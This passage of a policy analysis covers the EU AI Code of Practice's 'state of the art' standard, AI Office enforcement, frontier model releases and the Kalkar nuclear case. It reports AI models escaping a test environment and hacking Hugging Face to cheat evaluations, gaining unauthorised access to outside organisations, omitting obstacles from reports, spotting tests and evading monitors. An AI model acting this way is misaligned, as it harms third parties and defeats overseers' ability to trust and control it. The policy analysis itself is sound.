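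The three criteria rank methods but set no threshold for acceptable risk, which the Code leaves to the acceptance determination. In practice, companies and officials may treat using the best methods as proof that the risk is acceptable. If a provider has run every officially recognised test, its model can look certified as safe even if it has a problem those tests could never have detected.

Withholding a model, or limiting it to a few vetted users, is also technically feasible. If these options count as available measures, a provider facing a risk to the public almost always has a sufficient one, and the dispute is then about proportionality. Somebody has to decide whether removing a risk that no one can measure is worth losing the model's benefits. The memo favours caution under uncertainty "even at greater cost", but does not specify how much greater. An uncertain risk of losing control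 of a useful model could justify keeping it off the market, because the harm might be irreversible, but a slight and uncertain risk of minor errors hardly would.

Basing the standard on which methods are available can also weaken the incentive to invent better ones. If a provider pays for research into a better but expensive test, the test becomes feasible, and the provider may then have to use it on every later model. A provider that expects this may prefer to leave the research to others.

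### A register of recognised methods

The memo's three-step process would let outsiders supply measures that companies do not. First, monitoring reveals risks for which current measures are inadequate or absent. Researchers, companies or civil society groups then develop measures to fill those gaps and send them to the AI Office. Finally, the Office assesses the measures against the three criteria and announces any change to the state of the art. It can consult the Scientific Panel, a group of independent experts who advise on enforcing the Act.

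Eder and colleagues want the Office to issue guidance on matters such as how to assess a measure's effectiveness. They would also let the Panel give opinions on contested claims, and have the Office regularly collect advice from leading researchers and public AI safety institutes. They propose that the Office keep a register of current state-of-the-art measures, with restricted access to sensitive details. Regulators in some other industries already publish official lists of techniques.

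A register would be safer if it also listed the gaps found through monitoring. For example, it might state that no recognised method can show that a model is aligned if the model can detect when it is being tested. A provider would then find it hard to cite the rest of the register as proof that such a model is safe.

Although the memo emphasises the expert community, its last step gives the decision to the AI Office. This is probably unavoidable, because experts on frontier AI disagree about basic questions, and a provider choosing a test next month needs an answer from someone with the authority to give one. But the quality of the standard then depends on how quickly and well a single public office can work.

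By early December 2026, the Office appears to have published neither a register nor guidance on how to identify the state of the art. The nearest thing to such guidance is the European Commission's report *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (October 2026). It interprets Commitment 8 of the Code, on who inside a company is responsible for systemic risk, and distinguishes between overseeing risk, owning it, supporting and monitoring its management, and providing assurance.

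The report's method of interpretation is more relevant here than its subject. It considers the ordinary meaning of the text, the surrounding law, the purpose of the rule and the principle of *effet utile*, under which a provision should have practical effect. It also compares the Code's measures with best practice in other safety-critical industries. *Effet utile* would support Eder and colleagues on the state of the art, because a standard that providers set by agreement among themselves would have no effect beyond best practice.

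### Harmonised standards

European standards bodies could settle part of the question instead, because a harmonised standard would carry a presumption of conformity. No such standard appears to exist yet for frontier models. According to interface, legislators turned to a code partly because the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC can take years to produce a standard. Uuk noted in *The EU AI Act Newsletter* that the two bodies announced exceptional measures in autumn 2025 to speed up their work on the AI Act.

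Even a quickly drafted standard can become outdated. If a harmonised standard prescribes a particular deception test, a provider could keep the presumption of conformity after researchers have shown that models can detect the test, at least until someone revises the standard. The drafters could avoid this by requiring a procedure instead, such as comparing the provider's tests with the latest published research every year. Such a standard would stay current for longer, but someone would still have to judge whether the provider had made the comparison properly.

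The Act as originally adopted also let the Commission set common rules through an implementing act if no code was ready by August 2025 or if the AI Office found the code inadequate (Taylor Wessing, 2025). Such rules would let the Commission define the state of the art directly and with binding force. Because drafters finished the Code in July 2025, the Commission could have used this power only if the AI Office found the Code inadequate.

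### The Signatory Taskforce and marginal-risk clauses

In the absence of formal guidance, the AI Office has explained parts of the Code in meetings of the Signatory Taskforce, where it discusses with the companies that signed the Code how to carry out particular measures. The meeting on 27 March 2026 covered risk forecasts and manipulation scenarios. Eder and colleagues consider the Taskforce a useful near-term way to tell providers about the state of the art, but want the register to inform everyone else as well.

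At the fourth meeting, on 17 July, the Office explained how providers can study the use of a released model as part of their monitoring. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109* (Uuk, 2026) reports that information about real use complements tests before release and feeds into several stages of risk assessment. If a model can distinguish tests from ordinary use, logs of ordinary use may be among the best evidence of how it behaves. But a provider gets most of this evidence only after exposing people to the risk, which is one reason to release the model to a small group of users first.

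The meeting also covered the marginal-risk clauses that some developers include in their safety frameworks in case competitors deploy unsafe models. The AI Office told the signatories they could invoke such a clause only in exceptional circumstances and with "appropriate evidentiary and procedural safeguards". CADE's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations* gives a similar account.

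The Office's statement restricts these clauses but accepts that a company might sometimes rely on one, which is hard to reconcile with the acceptance rule in Measure 4.2. The most plausible way to reconcile the two is to treat a competitor's release as a fact in the risk assessment. The release can change how much harm a second model would add, but it cannot make an unacceptable risk acceptable.

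How much risk a second model adds depends on the kind of harm. If a rival has already released a model that helps people carry out a particular cyberattack, an attacker who can use that model may gain little from a second one that is equally good at the task. In that case, the marginal-risk argument has some merit.

Loss of control is different because each misaligned model can cause its own disaster. Suppose five companies each release a model with an independent 1 percent chance of escaping human control. The chance that at least one escapes is 1 − 0.99⁵, or about 4.9 percent. The fifth company adds nearly a full percentage point to that total, almost as much as the first, even though four rivals have already taken the same risk.

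The evidentiary safeguards could also be hard to meet. A company invoking the clause would presumably have to show that its competitor's model is unsafe. But in an evidence gap, it cannot establish how dangerous its own model is, even with complete access to it, and it knows far less about a competitor's. Two companies with such clauses could also each treat the other's latest release as the exceptional circumstance. If a company had to justify itself to the AI Office before invoking the clause, someone outside the race would at least have a chance to object.

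### The powers in force since August 2026

The duties on frontier developers have applied since 2 August 2025, but the AI Office could not enforce them until 2 August 2026, a date the amendments of July 2026 left unchanged (Wilson Sonsini, 2026). According to Bertuzzi's *EU Commission counts on scientific advisers to bridge AI models’ enforcement gap* (2025), the Commission had planned to rely on "qualified alerts" from the Scientific Panel during that year. But ERA Portal Austria's *Commission sets up expert bodies to strengthen AI Act enforcement* (2026) reported the appointment of the Panel's 60 members only in June 2026, so for most of the year there was apparently no Panel to send alerts.

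The Office can now demand documents under Article 91, run its own evaluations under Article 92 and request corrective measures under Article 93 (Martino Lena, *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, 2026). It can also restrict a model's access to the market and impose fines of up to 3 percent of global turnover or €15 million (Stan, *The EU can now inspect AI models*, 2026). It can fine a company just for refusing to answer a request for information. *Overview of the Code of Practice* (artificialintelligenceact.eu, 2025) also lists model recalls among the possible enforcement actions.

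These powers let the Office shape the state of the art one case at a time. It can make a provider explain in writing why it chose one deception test over a newer one. It can also run the newer test itself, which can show that the provider's results missed something. If it then requires the provider to adopt that test, other companies will probably take notice, even though the decision is addressed to one firm.

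The Office's power to evaluate models is less useful when there is a gap in the evidence, because a model that recognises a provider's tests may recognise the Office's tests too. Neither side would then learn anything from a second clean result. The power to demand a justification may be more useful in that case, because the Office can use it without proof of misalignment.

The Scientific Panel could help settle disputes about methods, since its remit includes evaluation methodologies as well as systemic risks. It had first met by early August, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). The AI Office had also appointed Alessandro Abate, an Oxford computer scientist whose subjects include model testing, as its Lead Scientific Adviser. The Panel does not appear to have published an opinion on the state of the art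 by early December.

### The first requests for information

On 24 August, three weeks after its powers took effect, the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information to providers of general-purpose models. Providers of models with systemic risk received additional questions about their duties under Article 55. Mätzler, whose firm represents providers, writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the Office was very cooperative before August. Mätzler reads the requests as a sign that the Office now expects companies to have their documents ready and to have signed the Code or found another way to comply.

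The requests covered cybersecurity, safety and copyright, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. They followed several security incidents at AI laboratories. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that two OpenAI models broke out of a test environment in July and hacked into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, to cheat on their own evaluation. An Anthropic model also gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations.

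In October, the Commission's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, said that the Office had asked about "security, external evaluation and monitoring how models are used". Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), citing Euronews, adds that the Office sent OpenAI and Anthropic its requests after finding that the documents they had volunteered were insufficient.

In November, the Commission asked the two companies for more information. According to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), it wanted to know how many incidents had occurred, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their risk assessment and safety practices in response. It also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming technically harder to monitor.

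The best available method for monitoring a model could become less effective over time, although people tend to assume it will improve. If developers rely on reading a model's written reasoning, and each new model's reasoning reveals less of what the model is doing, reading it may remain the best method while detecting less misconduct every year. A provider could then use the state of the art at every release and still know less about each successive model.

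Whether the Act covers the incidents at all is also disputed. The Act generally exempts testing before a model's release, and the Hugging Face attack began in a test. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) reports that *The New York Times* therefore described the attack as a murky area for enforcement. A broad reading of the exemption would leave a dangerous experiment outside the Act even if it harmed another company. As written, the Code is stricter, because its acceptance rule also covers development.

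On 6 December the Commission was "currently assessing" the companies' replies and could open formal investigations before the end of the month, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026), citing Bloomberg. A formal decision on either company's testing could be the first to explain what the Commission means by the state of the art. But the cases concern agents that escaped and caused harm, so they may settle little about a model that has passed every test but whose safety nobody can establish.

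### Staffing and the providers' own definitions

The unit responsible for evaluating these models is small. Stan put it at 36 people in July, and *The New York Times* counted about 40 in the Office's AI safety unit in September. If the Code applies to 5 to 15 providers, as its chairs assumed, 36 people would be two to seven per provider, even if they do nothing else. The chairs recommended a dramatic increase in funding and staff, in a statement reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents*. Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament, said after the summer's incidents that enforcement was "not on the level" he would like.

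More staff would help the Office check what companies tell it. In November, The Future Society and other groups, joined by the computer scientist Stuart Russell, complained in an open letter that the Act's most demanding duties depend on providers' own declarations. They want the EU to be able to verify evaluation results and computing power figures itself.

Even verified results can be hard to compare. GovAI's *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act* found that providers have considerable discretion over how they evaluate and report biological risks, and use different methods, baselines and formats. If one company compares its model's help with what a novice could find online and another compares it with an older model's help, nobody can tell from the scores which model is more dangerous. GovAI also found that trusted-access programmes, which give selected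 users a model with fewer restrictions, receive less consistent attention than ordinary releases. This is a weakness for any developer that hopes to manage gaps in its evidence by restricting access.

Martino Lena goes further, arguing that the Office enforces the law against definitions that providers largely control, and that companies make value judgements that look like technical choices. In one of her examples, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra sometimes refused a dangerous task during testing, which left it unclear whether the model could have done it. OpenAI counted these refusals as successes because it preferred overestimating a dangerous capability to missing one. The choice is cautious and defensible, and OpenAI disclosed it. But a company that counted refusals as failures could run the same test and report a much safer model.

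She proposes that the AI Office maintain a public taxonomy of the points in a model's development where such judgements arise. Providers would have to say what they decided at each point and why, which would let the Office identify and challenge companies' unusual choices. Providers would still make their own decisions, because she considers fixed safety standards too ambitious for such a fast-moving technology.

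This would complement the register that Eder and colleagues want. A provider can use a register to find out which deception test to run, but under the taxonomy it would also have to explain how it scored ambiguous answers and why it stopped testing when it did. Martino Lena doubts that better science alone can settle what counts as harmful or as a good evaluation. If she is right, expert validation can identify the best methods, but someone still has to decide, partly on political grounds, how much uncertainty to tolerate when those methods give no clear answer.

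The EU may first gain closer access to the companies. Hungary has proposed placing EU safety teams inside frontier laboratories, and the European AI Office has invited sign-ups for a workshop on embedded evaluations, in which evaluators work inside a company. Officials working there could see which tests the company ran and discarded before it wrote its report. They would still need their own standard for judging the results.

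## Recent model releases in which testing could not settle the risk

OpenAI's release of GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November 2026 closely resembles the standing example. The model had reached the company's own thresholds for dangerous capabilities, so OpenAI could not argue that it was too weak to cause serious harm. It did about as well on alignment tests as the previous model but showed more signs of detecting that it was being tested. OpenAI released it with stronger safeguards.

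### What OpenAI tested and found

OpenAI's safety policy, the Preparedness Framework, sets thresholds for dangerous capabilities, with Critical above High. In the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), OpenAI rated GPT-6.2 Astra Critical for cybersecurity. A model meets that threshold if, with the right tools, it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI rated the model High for biological and chemical risks and for AI self-improvement, roughly the ability to speed up the development of better AI. No model OpenAI had previously released had reached High for self-improvement.

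Some of the alignment tests placed the model in a simulated workplace and recorded whether it took improper actions. Others checked whether it was honest about obstacles. For example, an agent asked to summarise five files might find one missing and summarise the other four without saying so. OpenAI also looked for what it calls metagaming, in which a model reasons in writing about how someone will grade or monitor its work.

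According to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the model scored about the same as its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, on most alignment tests. It took fewer improper actions in the simulated workplaces but failed to mention obstacles more often in two tests. Extra instructions in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, substantially reduced these omissions.

The reassurance from "about the same" depends on GPT-6 Astra's results in September. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a simulation that used more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, in which GPT-6 Astra received roughly half as many flags for serious misaligned behaviour as the older GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's models had hacked Hugging Face in July, and in response the company built a test that gives a model a difficult or impossible task and records whether it goes beyond its authorised target. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*,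 GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48 percent of the time without its production safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra never did.

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) asked a similar question and got the opposite ranking. For *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026), AISI asked each model only to complete a cybersecurity evaluation in a fully simulated environment. It switched off GPT-6 Astra's cybersecurity filters to see what the model would attempt without them. GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorised attacks more often than GPT-5.6 Sol or GPT-5.5.

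Both results can be accurate for their own settings, since a model can learn to respect one boundary without respecting another. Six days after publishing the September card, OpenAI revised it to explain how its own test relates to the model's training. It added that the absence of observed failures "does not establish reliability across settings". A bank could not tell from these two results whether GPT-6 Astra would stay within its limits on the bank's own network.

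### External validity when a model recognises tests

Evaluation awareness undermines the external validity that the Code requires, because two models with the same test score may behave very differently in use.

Suppose an older model recognises half its tests and behaves perfectly in those, but misbehaves in 2 percent of the rest, so testers record a rate of 1 percent. A newer model recognises 80 percent of its tests, also behaves perfectly in those, and misbehaves in 5 percent of the rest, so testers again record 1 percent. If both models behave in ordinary use as they do in tests they don't recognise, the newer one misbehaves two and a half times as often.

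These figures are invented, but GPT-6.2 Astra's scores stayed roughly level while signs that it recognized tests increased. Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who reviews system cards in detail, expects tests to become more misleading over time, so he interprets similar scores as a sign that developers are losing ground (*GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, 2026). He may be right, but the scores would look the same if the model had become better at spotting tests and its conduct had not worsened.

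Awareness of being tested can also make a model look worse than it is. A model that suspects AISI's network is simulated might treat an attack as part of the exercise, but be more careful on a real network. The summer's incidents are a reason not to rely on this explanation, because the models involved attacked real organisations.

Testers often measure a model's awareness of testing by counting how often its written reasoning mentions that it may be in a test. Apollo Research, an independent evaluator, found such remarks in 43 percent of samples from a version of GPT-5.5 but in 16 percent from GPT-5.6 Sol, according to the news site Forkast. The newsletter Transformer reports that GPT-6 Astra made them much more often than GPT-5.6 Sol. The earlier fall might mean that GPT-5.6 Sol recognised fewer tests, or only that it mentioned them less. GPT-6 Astra writes out less of its reasoning than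 its predecessors did, so the count may understate its awareness.

Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour it found in GPT-6 Astra "do not provide substantial evidence about the model's alignment or misalignment". GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of awareness, so low rates for that model would presumably be no more informative.

OpenAI's simulation with internal coding tasks is probably a better guide, because the tasks resemble real work. But it counted monitor flags, and OpenAI reported in the same card that GPT-6 Astra was harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol. If two models misbehaved equally often, but a monitor caught 80 percent of the first model's misconduct and 40 percent of the second's, the second would receive half as many flags. Outsiders cannot tell from the published ratio how much of the improvement came from better conduct.

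OpenAI has signed the Code, and its disclosure of the awareness findings partly documents how its tests differ from real conditions. On the more lenient reading of external validity, this may satisfy the rules on evaluation, but it is not enough to decide whether the risk is acceptable.

### OpenAI's grounds for release

OpenAI's published case for releasing GPT-6.2 Astra relies heavily on safeguards. The company wrote that it had applied "our strongest safeguards yet". It had also tightened its internal security against both malicious people and misaligned behaviour by the model. When it released GPT-6 Astra, it had already begun monitoring for misalignment whenever customers let the model use tools, and had introduced alignment tests that could block a model from internal use.

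Relying on safeguards is a reasonable way to deal with doubtful alignment tests. If the safeguards would stop a misaligned model, OpenAI does not need to know whether the model is aligned. Mowshowitz, a critic of the release, accepts that monitors could for now catch some attempts at sabotage or escape.

OpenAI also found that GPT-6.2 Astra was better than GPT-6 Astra at evading monitors in some tests. Monitoring is supposed to compensate for unreliable evidence of alignment, but it is becoming less reliable too. Matching GPT-6 Astra's alignment would support a release if OpenAI had strong evidence that GPT-6 Astra was safe, but Apollo had found that its own tests provided little evidence either way.

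The headline findings do not by themselves explain how a company can conclude from tests of doubtful validity that a risk is acceptable with a margin for error. But none of this establishes that GPT-6.2 Astra is dangerous or that OpenAI breached the Code. A signatory must give its full justification to the AI Office, not to the public, and OpenAI may have given the Office evidence it has not published.

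Outside testers could say more about misuse. SecureBio, which works on biological threats, received access on 26 October and tested several versions of the model, some without their usual protections. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes an early version that rarely refused requests for help evading biological screening once OpenAI had disabled the model's separate filters. SecureBio told OpenAI, which supplied an updated version that refused every request in the test. The versions with full production safeguards had refused throughout.

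SecureBio could find this fault and check the repair because anyone can see whether a model refuses a request. A successful retest on the same requests mainly confirms that OpenAI fixed the fault it knew about, but testers can't confirm even that much about a model's hidden aims. SecureBio also had only about 15 working days before it delivered its final report on 13 November, while the Code treats at least 20 as adequate for most evaluations. OpenAI's own teams may have had longer.

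### Claude Opus 4 in May 2025

Eighteen months earlier, Anthropic had been unsure what one of its models could do, rather than what it was inclined to do. The company's Responsible Scaling Policy at the time tied safeguards to a model's capabilities. It required a stricter set, AI Safety Level 3, for any model that could significantly help people with basic technical training make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

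Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 on 22 May 2025 with stricter safeguards as a precaution. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* explains that Anthropic had not established that the model had crossed the threshold requiring them, but could no longer clearly rule this out, as it had for every earlier model. The safeguards included real-time filters for weapons-related content in conversations and better protection against theft of the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model.

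Anthropic's policy required stricter safeguards for Opus 4 unless the company could show that the model was unable to help a novice build a weapon. Anthropic lacked that proof, so the stricter safeguards applied. If the policy had instead required proof of danger, Anthropic could have released the model with the lighter safeguards until someone demonstrated that it could give such help.

The same approach is harder to use for loss of control, where developers would have to assume that a model is misaligned and check whether the safeguards would contain it. Testers could attack Opus 4's weapons filters and count how often they got through. A misaligned model would itself be the attacker, and it might hold back whenever a situation looked like a test. Opus 4 is therefore a good precedent for adding safeguards when a capability test is inconclusive, but a weak precedent for releasing a model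 when alignment tests are inconclusive.

### Anthropic's changing policy on pauses

The original 2023 version of Anthropic's policy also committed the company to pause the training of more powerful models if the safety measures they required were not ready. Such a commitment could determine what happens when testing cannot settle the risk, because a developer that could not show its safeguards were adequate would have to stop.

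In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause unilaterally. It argued that if one careful developer paused while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace of development. The new policy separates what Anthropic will do on its own from what it recommends for the industry, and it relies more on published risk reports, such as the one from August.

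Like a marginal-risk clause, this reasoning makes a company's caution depend on its rivals. It has some merit, because a promise that a company would abandon under pressure protects nobody, and regulators can plan better around a policy that the company will follow. But a commitment to pause is useful precisely when pausing would put the company at a disadvantage, and Anthropic removed its commitment as its models were becoming harder to assess.

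Later in the year, Anthropic moved back towards restraint. In June, it wrote that the world would benefit from having the option to slow or temporarily pause AI development, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). In September, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) for slower gains in capability so that risk prevention could keep up.

On 30 November, Amodei (2026) announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic had delayed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns from a very large body of data. Amodei wrote that no incident had prompted the delay and that the company wanted a higher standard of alignment and security for the next generation than it had at the time. Anthropic also paused the general release of new frontier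 models until its misuse filters improve. As an experiment, it will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for capabilities research. Smaller-scale research continues.

The pause on releases depends on filters, which people can attack and measure, so outsiders could in principle check whether Anthropic has met its own condition. The delay in training is partly about alignment, and it lasts until January rather than until a particular finding. If Anthropic has no better way to establish alignment by then, it will have to decide again whether to go ahead.

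Six days before the announcement, *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) reported in Axios that many employees of the two companies no longer believed their strongest internal models could be safely released. Some thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted training to stop. Staff were also debating whether to use future frontier models only internally. OpenAI replied that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic replied that keeping a model internal does not make it safe, and that the company might slow down or hold back.

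The report relies on more than two dozen unnamed sources, and employees' worries are not test results. But these people have seen models that outsiders have not, and their doubts could matter legally, because a company would struggle to tell the AI Office that it had no reason to question its tests if its own researchers were questioning them. Keeping a model in-house would not exempt it from the Code's acceptance rule.

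### Evaluators inside the companies

An outside evaluator usually gets a few weeks with a model and sees only what the developer chooses to share. Both companies have begun to let some evaluators work inside the company. Anthropic announced on 15 October, in *An update on independent evaluators*, that it had given six staff members of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, access similar to an employee's. It compared them to bank examiners who work full time inside the bank they supervise. Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

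OpenAI followed in mid-November, announcing agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Each organisation works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

Evaluators inside a company are well placed to provide the independent validation that Eder and colleagues want. An evaluator with enough access could check whether a test resembles the model's training material, which would help in judging a score like GPT-6 Astra's 0 percent. They could also look for tests the company ran but left out of its report, or compare a model's behavior in tests with logs of its everyday work.

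Redactions limit how much this helps everyone else. If OpenAI redacts the details of a deception test as confidential, outsiders have to trust the evaluator, and evaluators depend on the companies for access. METR works inside both firms, which should help it notice when one uses a better method than the other. It also means much of the field's independent checking depends on one organisation's judgement.

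A report can influence a release only if it arrives in time. AISI tested GPT-6 Astra before its launch on 3 September but did not publish its findings until 28 September. Evaluators can still warn the developer privately before they publish, as SecureBio did, but customers and competing laboratories have to wait for the published report.

### Whether one developer's restraint raises the standard

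Amodei believes that one company's good practices can lead the rest of the industry to follow, which he calls a "Race to the Top". Anthropic asks people who join because of a particular safety practice to tell the companies they turned down that this was the reason. He writes that those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice after a few candidates do this. The effect is strongest if the careful company is in the lead, but he acknowledges that staying there also speeds up the field.

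The spread of embedded evaluators fits his account. Anthropic committed to them in September and began in October, and OpenAI announced its own arrangement a month later. But Anthropic's example was not the only influence. Amodei notes that the White House Accord on Super Intelligence advocated similar steps across the industry, and the summer's incidents had given every developer a reason to invite scrutiny.

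The Code offers a more direct route because it defines the state of the art as the forefront of the field, in governance as well as research. A single company can in principle advance it, and other signatories must keep up whenever they update their safety frameworks. If Anthropic added a clear rule to its framework for when to delay training, the AI Office could ask other signatories why theirs had no such rule.

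Other developers can learn from the six-week delay that Anthropic found its own alignment and security insufficient for the next generation of models, but the announcement does not yet give them a rule for judging when their own standards are too low. Amodei describes the company's actions as first steps that it hopes to formalise over time.

Delaying a release is also harder to copy than a test. A laboratory can run a rival's published deception test in a few days and lose little, but if it copies a delay, it may lose customers to every competitor that does not. Amodei calls six weeks very substantial in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. That comparison indicates how much Anthropic gives up by waiting, and it helps explain why others may decline to follow.

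The February change is further evidence against relying on example. For more than two years, Anthropic had publicly promised to pause if its safeguards fell behind, then withdrew the promise, partly because of what its competitors might do. Knowledge of a better test remains once a laboratory has published it, even if that laboratory stops using it, but a governance practice can disappear when its only adopter gives it up. The Code does not specify whether an abandoned practice is still part of the forefront.

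Some critics consider the delay far too short. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) sets out the views of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Its forecasters estimated that Anthropic's training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. They think that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than America's lead over China, and so would probably need an international agreement. Amodei thinks the right choices can make the risk very small and that halting development is neither feasible nor desirable. Their dispute is largely about how long alignment research will take. Delays of a few weeks at several companies could make a real difference if the research needs only another year or two, but not if it needs decades.

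The forecast estimates how much time the delay gains, not how it affects other companies' standards. It also covers only part of what Anthropic is doing, since a commenter on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) pointed out that the company is moving a significant number of researchers from capabilities to alignment and safety.

In June, OpenAI argued that "democratic governments — not private companies acting alone" must determine the rules and safeguards. OpenAI has an interest in saying this because it profits from releasing models, but the argument applies to cautious companies too. If Anthropic's choices set the standard for everyone, its executives would in effect be regulating their competitors, which raises a question of legitimacy. Amodei himself wants laws that require risk assessments, audits and embedded evaluators, and that limit how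 fast AI may advance. Such laws would also remove much of the disadvantage of acting alone.

Until then, the delays are most useful as evidence of how much delay a developer can sustain commercially. OpenAI paused some frontier training for two weeks after the Hugging Face incident. It also held back certain larger runs until it had set stricter requirements, and restarted one of them on 28 August. If a signatory tells the AI Office that waiting for better evidence would be commercially impossible, the Office can point to two of the signatory's closest competitors, which both stopped and remained at the frontier.

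## The Kalkar reactor case: when technology cannot yet deliver the required safety

Anthropic and OpenAI decided for themselves when to pause and resume, whereas under German nuclear law a public authority makes that decision. An operator needs a licence, and the authority must refuse it if a protection is scientifically necessary but engineers cannot yet build it. The Federal Constitutional Court endorsed this rule in its 1978 decision on the Kalkar reactor.

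### The dispute over the reactor

The Kalkar plant was a fast breeder, a reactor that runs on plutonium and can produce more nuclear fuel than it consumes. On 18 December 1972 the authorities issued a first partial construction permit. The owner of a farm within a mile of the site sued to have the permit revoked. A local court rejected the claim, but the appeal court doubted that the law behind the permit was constitutional. It thought parliament should have set more concrete criteria for a technology with such serious implications for public safety, and it referred the question to the Constitutional Court.

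Section 7 of the Atomic Energy Act allows a licence only if the applicant has taken the precautions against damage that are necessary according to the state of science and technology. It does not specify how thick the concrete must be or how rare an accident must be. The Federal Constitutional Court upheld the section in *Kalkar Case 1* on 8 August 1978. The judges thought rigid rules would impede both technical development and the protection of people's rights, and would be "regression at the expense of safety". They accepted that vague terms leave officials, and judges if someone sues, with the difficulty of deciding what those terms require.

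The judges explained what the statute requires of the licensing authority. They did not decide whether the Kalkar reactor was safe, and they did not refuse anyone a licence. The reactor came before the court again after the Chernobyl disaster of 1986, in a case brought by the state of North Rhine-Westphalia. It never went into operation, although, according to Quimbee's *The Kalkar II Nuclear Power Plant Case*, it had been meeting all the prescribed licensing requirements.

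### Three standards and how a court checks each

The judges compared three phrases that German legislators use to tie safety rules to technology. Each phrase relies on the knowledge of different people, and stricter standards are harder for a court to check.

Under the "generally recognised rules of technology" standard, a court only has to find out what most practitioners think. In a dispute about a boiler valve, for example, the judge can ask experienced boiler engineers which valves the trade regards as sound. This is fairly easy, but the trade's opinion lags behind new developments.

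Under the "state of the art" standard (*Stand der Technik*), a technical solution no longer has to be generally recognized or confirmed in practice. The relevant knowledge is that of the engineers working on the newest solutions, who may be few, so a judge can no longer settle a technical dispute by finding the majority view. If one manufacturer says its new valve prevents explosions and others doubt it, the court has to examine the evidence and decide who is right.

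The strictest standard, the "state of science and technology", applies to nuclear plants. It depends on what researchers' latest findings show to be necessary, so a court might have to consider competing theories of how a reactor core behaves when it melts. English translations can hide the difference between this standard and the previous one. The German environment ministry (BMUV), in *Constitution and Laws*, translates the nuclear standard as "state-of-the-art of science and technology", which an English reader could easily take for the ordinary state of the art.

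### No licence until the protection exists

In the Kalkar decision, the Constitutional Court held that operators must take every precaution that is necessary according to the latest scientific knowledge. If engineers cannot yet implement one of these precautions, the authority may not grant the licence, so current technical feasibility does not limit what the law requires. The court took this rule from an earlier Federal Administrative Court judgment about a reactor at Würgassen. Ernst Benda, the Constitutional Court's president, quoted this part of the decision, its most important passage, in a lecture printed in Benda, Joschek and colleagues' *Technische Risiken und Recht* (1981).

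Suppose scientists establish that a reactor's outer shell must withstand a certain explosion, but the strongest shell anyone can build could withstand only an explosion half as powerful. Under a state-of-the-art standard, the operator could fit that shell and argue that it had done all the law required. The nuclear standard instead requires the operator to wait until someone builds a strong enough shell, or to design a reactor in which the explosion cannot happen.

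Critics thought this went too far. According to Benda, the legal scholar Rudolf Lukes complained that the courts had reduced "science and technology" to science alone and equated science with the whole of human knowledge. Benda conceded that a standard based on human knowledge can lead to unlimited safety demands, including some that nobody could meet. This can happen because researchers can nearly always think of another way for a machine to fail.

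### Residual risk

The Constitutional Court limited the demand by accepting residual risk. An authority may license a plant if damage is "practically excluded" according to the state of science and technology. Some uncertainty remains because human knowledge is limited, and the judges held that everyone has to bear it as a socially acceptable burden. They reasoned that requiring absolute safety would rule out almost any official approval of technology.

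The court required the acceptable probability of damage to fall as the possible harm grows. It did not prescribe a number or a formula, but a calculation of expected deaths can illustrate the principle. If an accident that kills ten people has a probability of 1 in 1,000 a year, the expected toll is 0.01 deaths a year. An accident that kills 100,000 people has the same expected toll only if its probability is 1 in 10 million a year. The court left the executive, meaning the licensing authorities and the ministries above them, to decide which risks to accept.

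Scholars disagreed about how far cost should affect the required level of safety. The law professor Marburger, in *Das technische Risiko als Rechtsproblem*, pointed out that any safety standard short of perfection accepts a statistically certain number of deaths, and thought it better to admit this openly. He argued that regulators should also count the risk of doing without a technology, since a country that made its power stations too expensive to run could endanger the people it meant to protect. Some scholars wanted regulators to weigh such considerations only for mere risks and to require protection against real dangers whatever the cost. Marburger doubted that anyone could clearly separate the two, because a danger is only a larger risk. Benda thought cost could play some part in deciding where residual risk begins, but he insisted that feasibility must not determine how much risk is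 acceptable.

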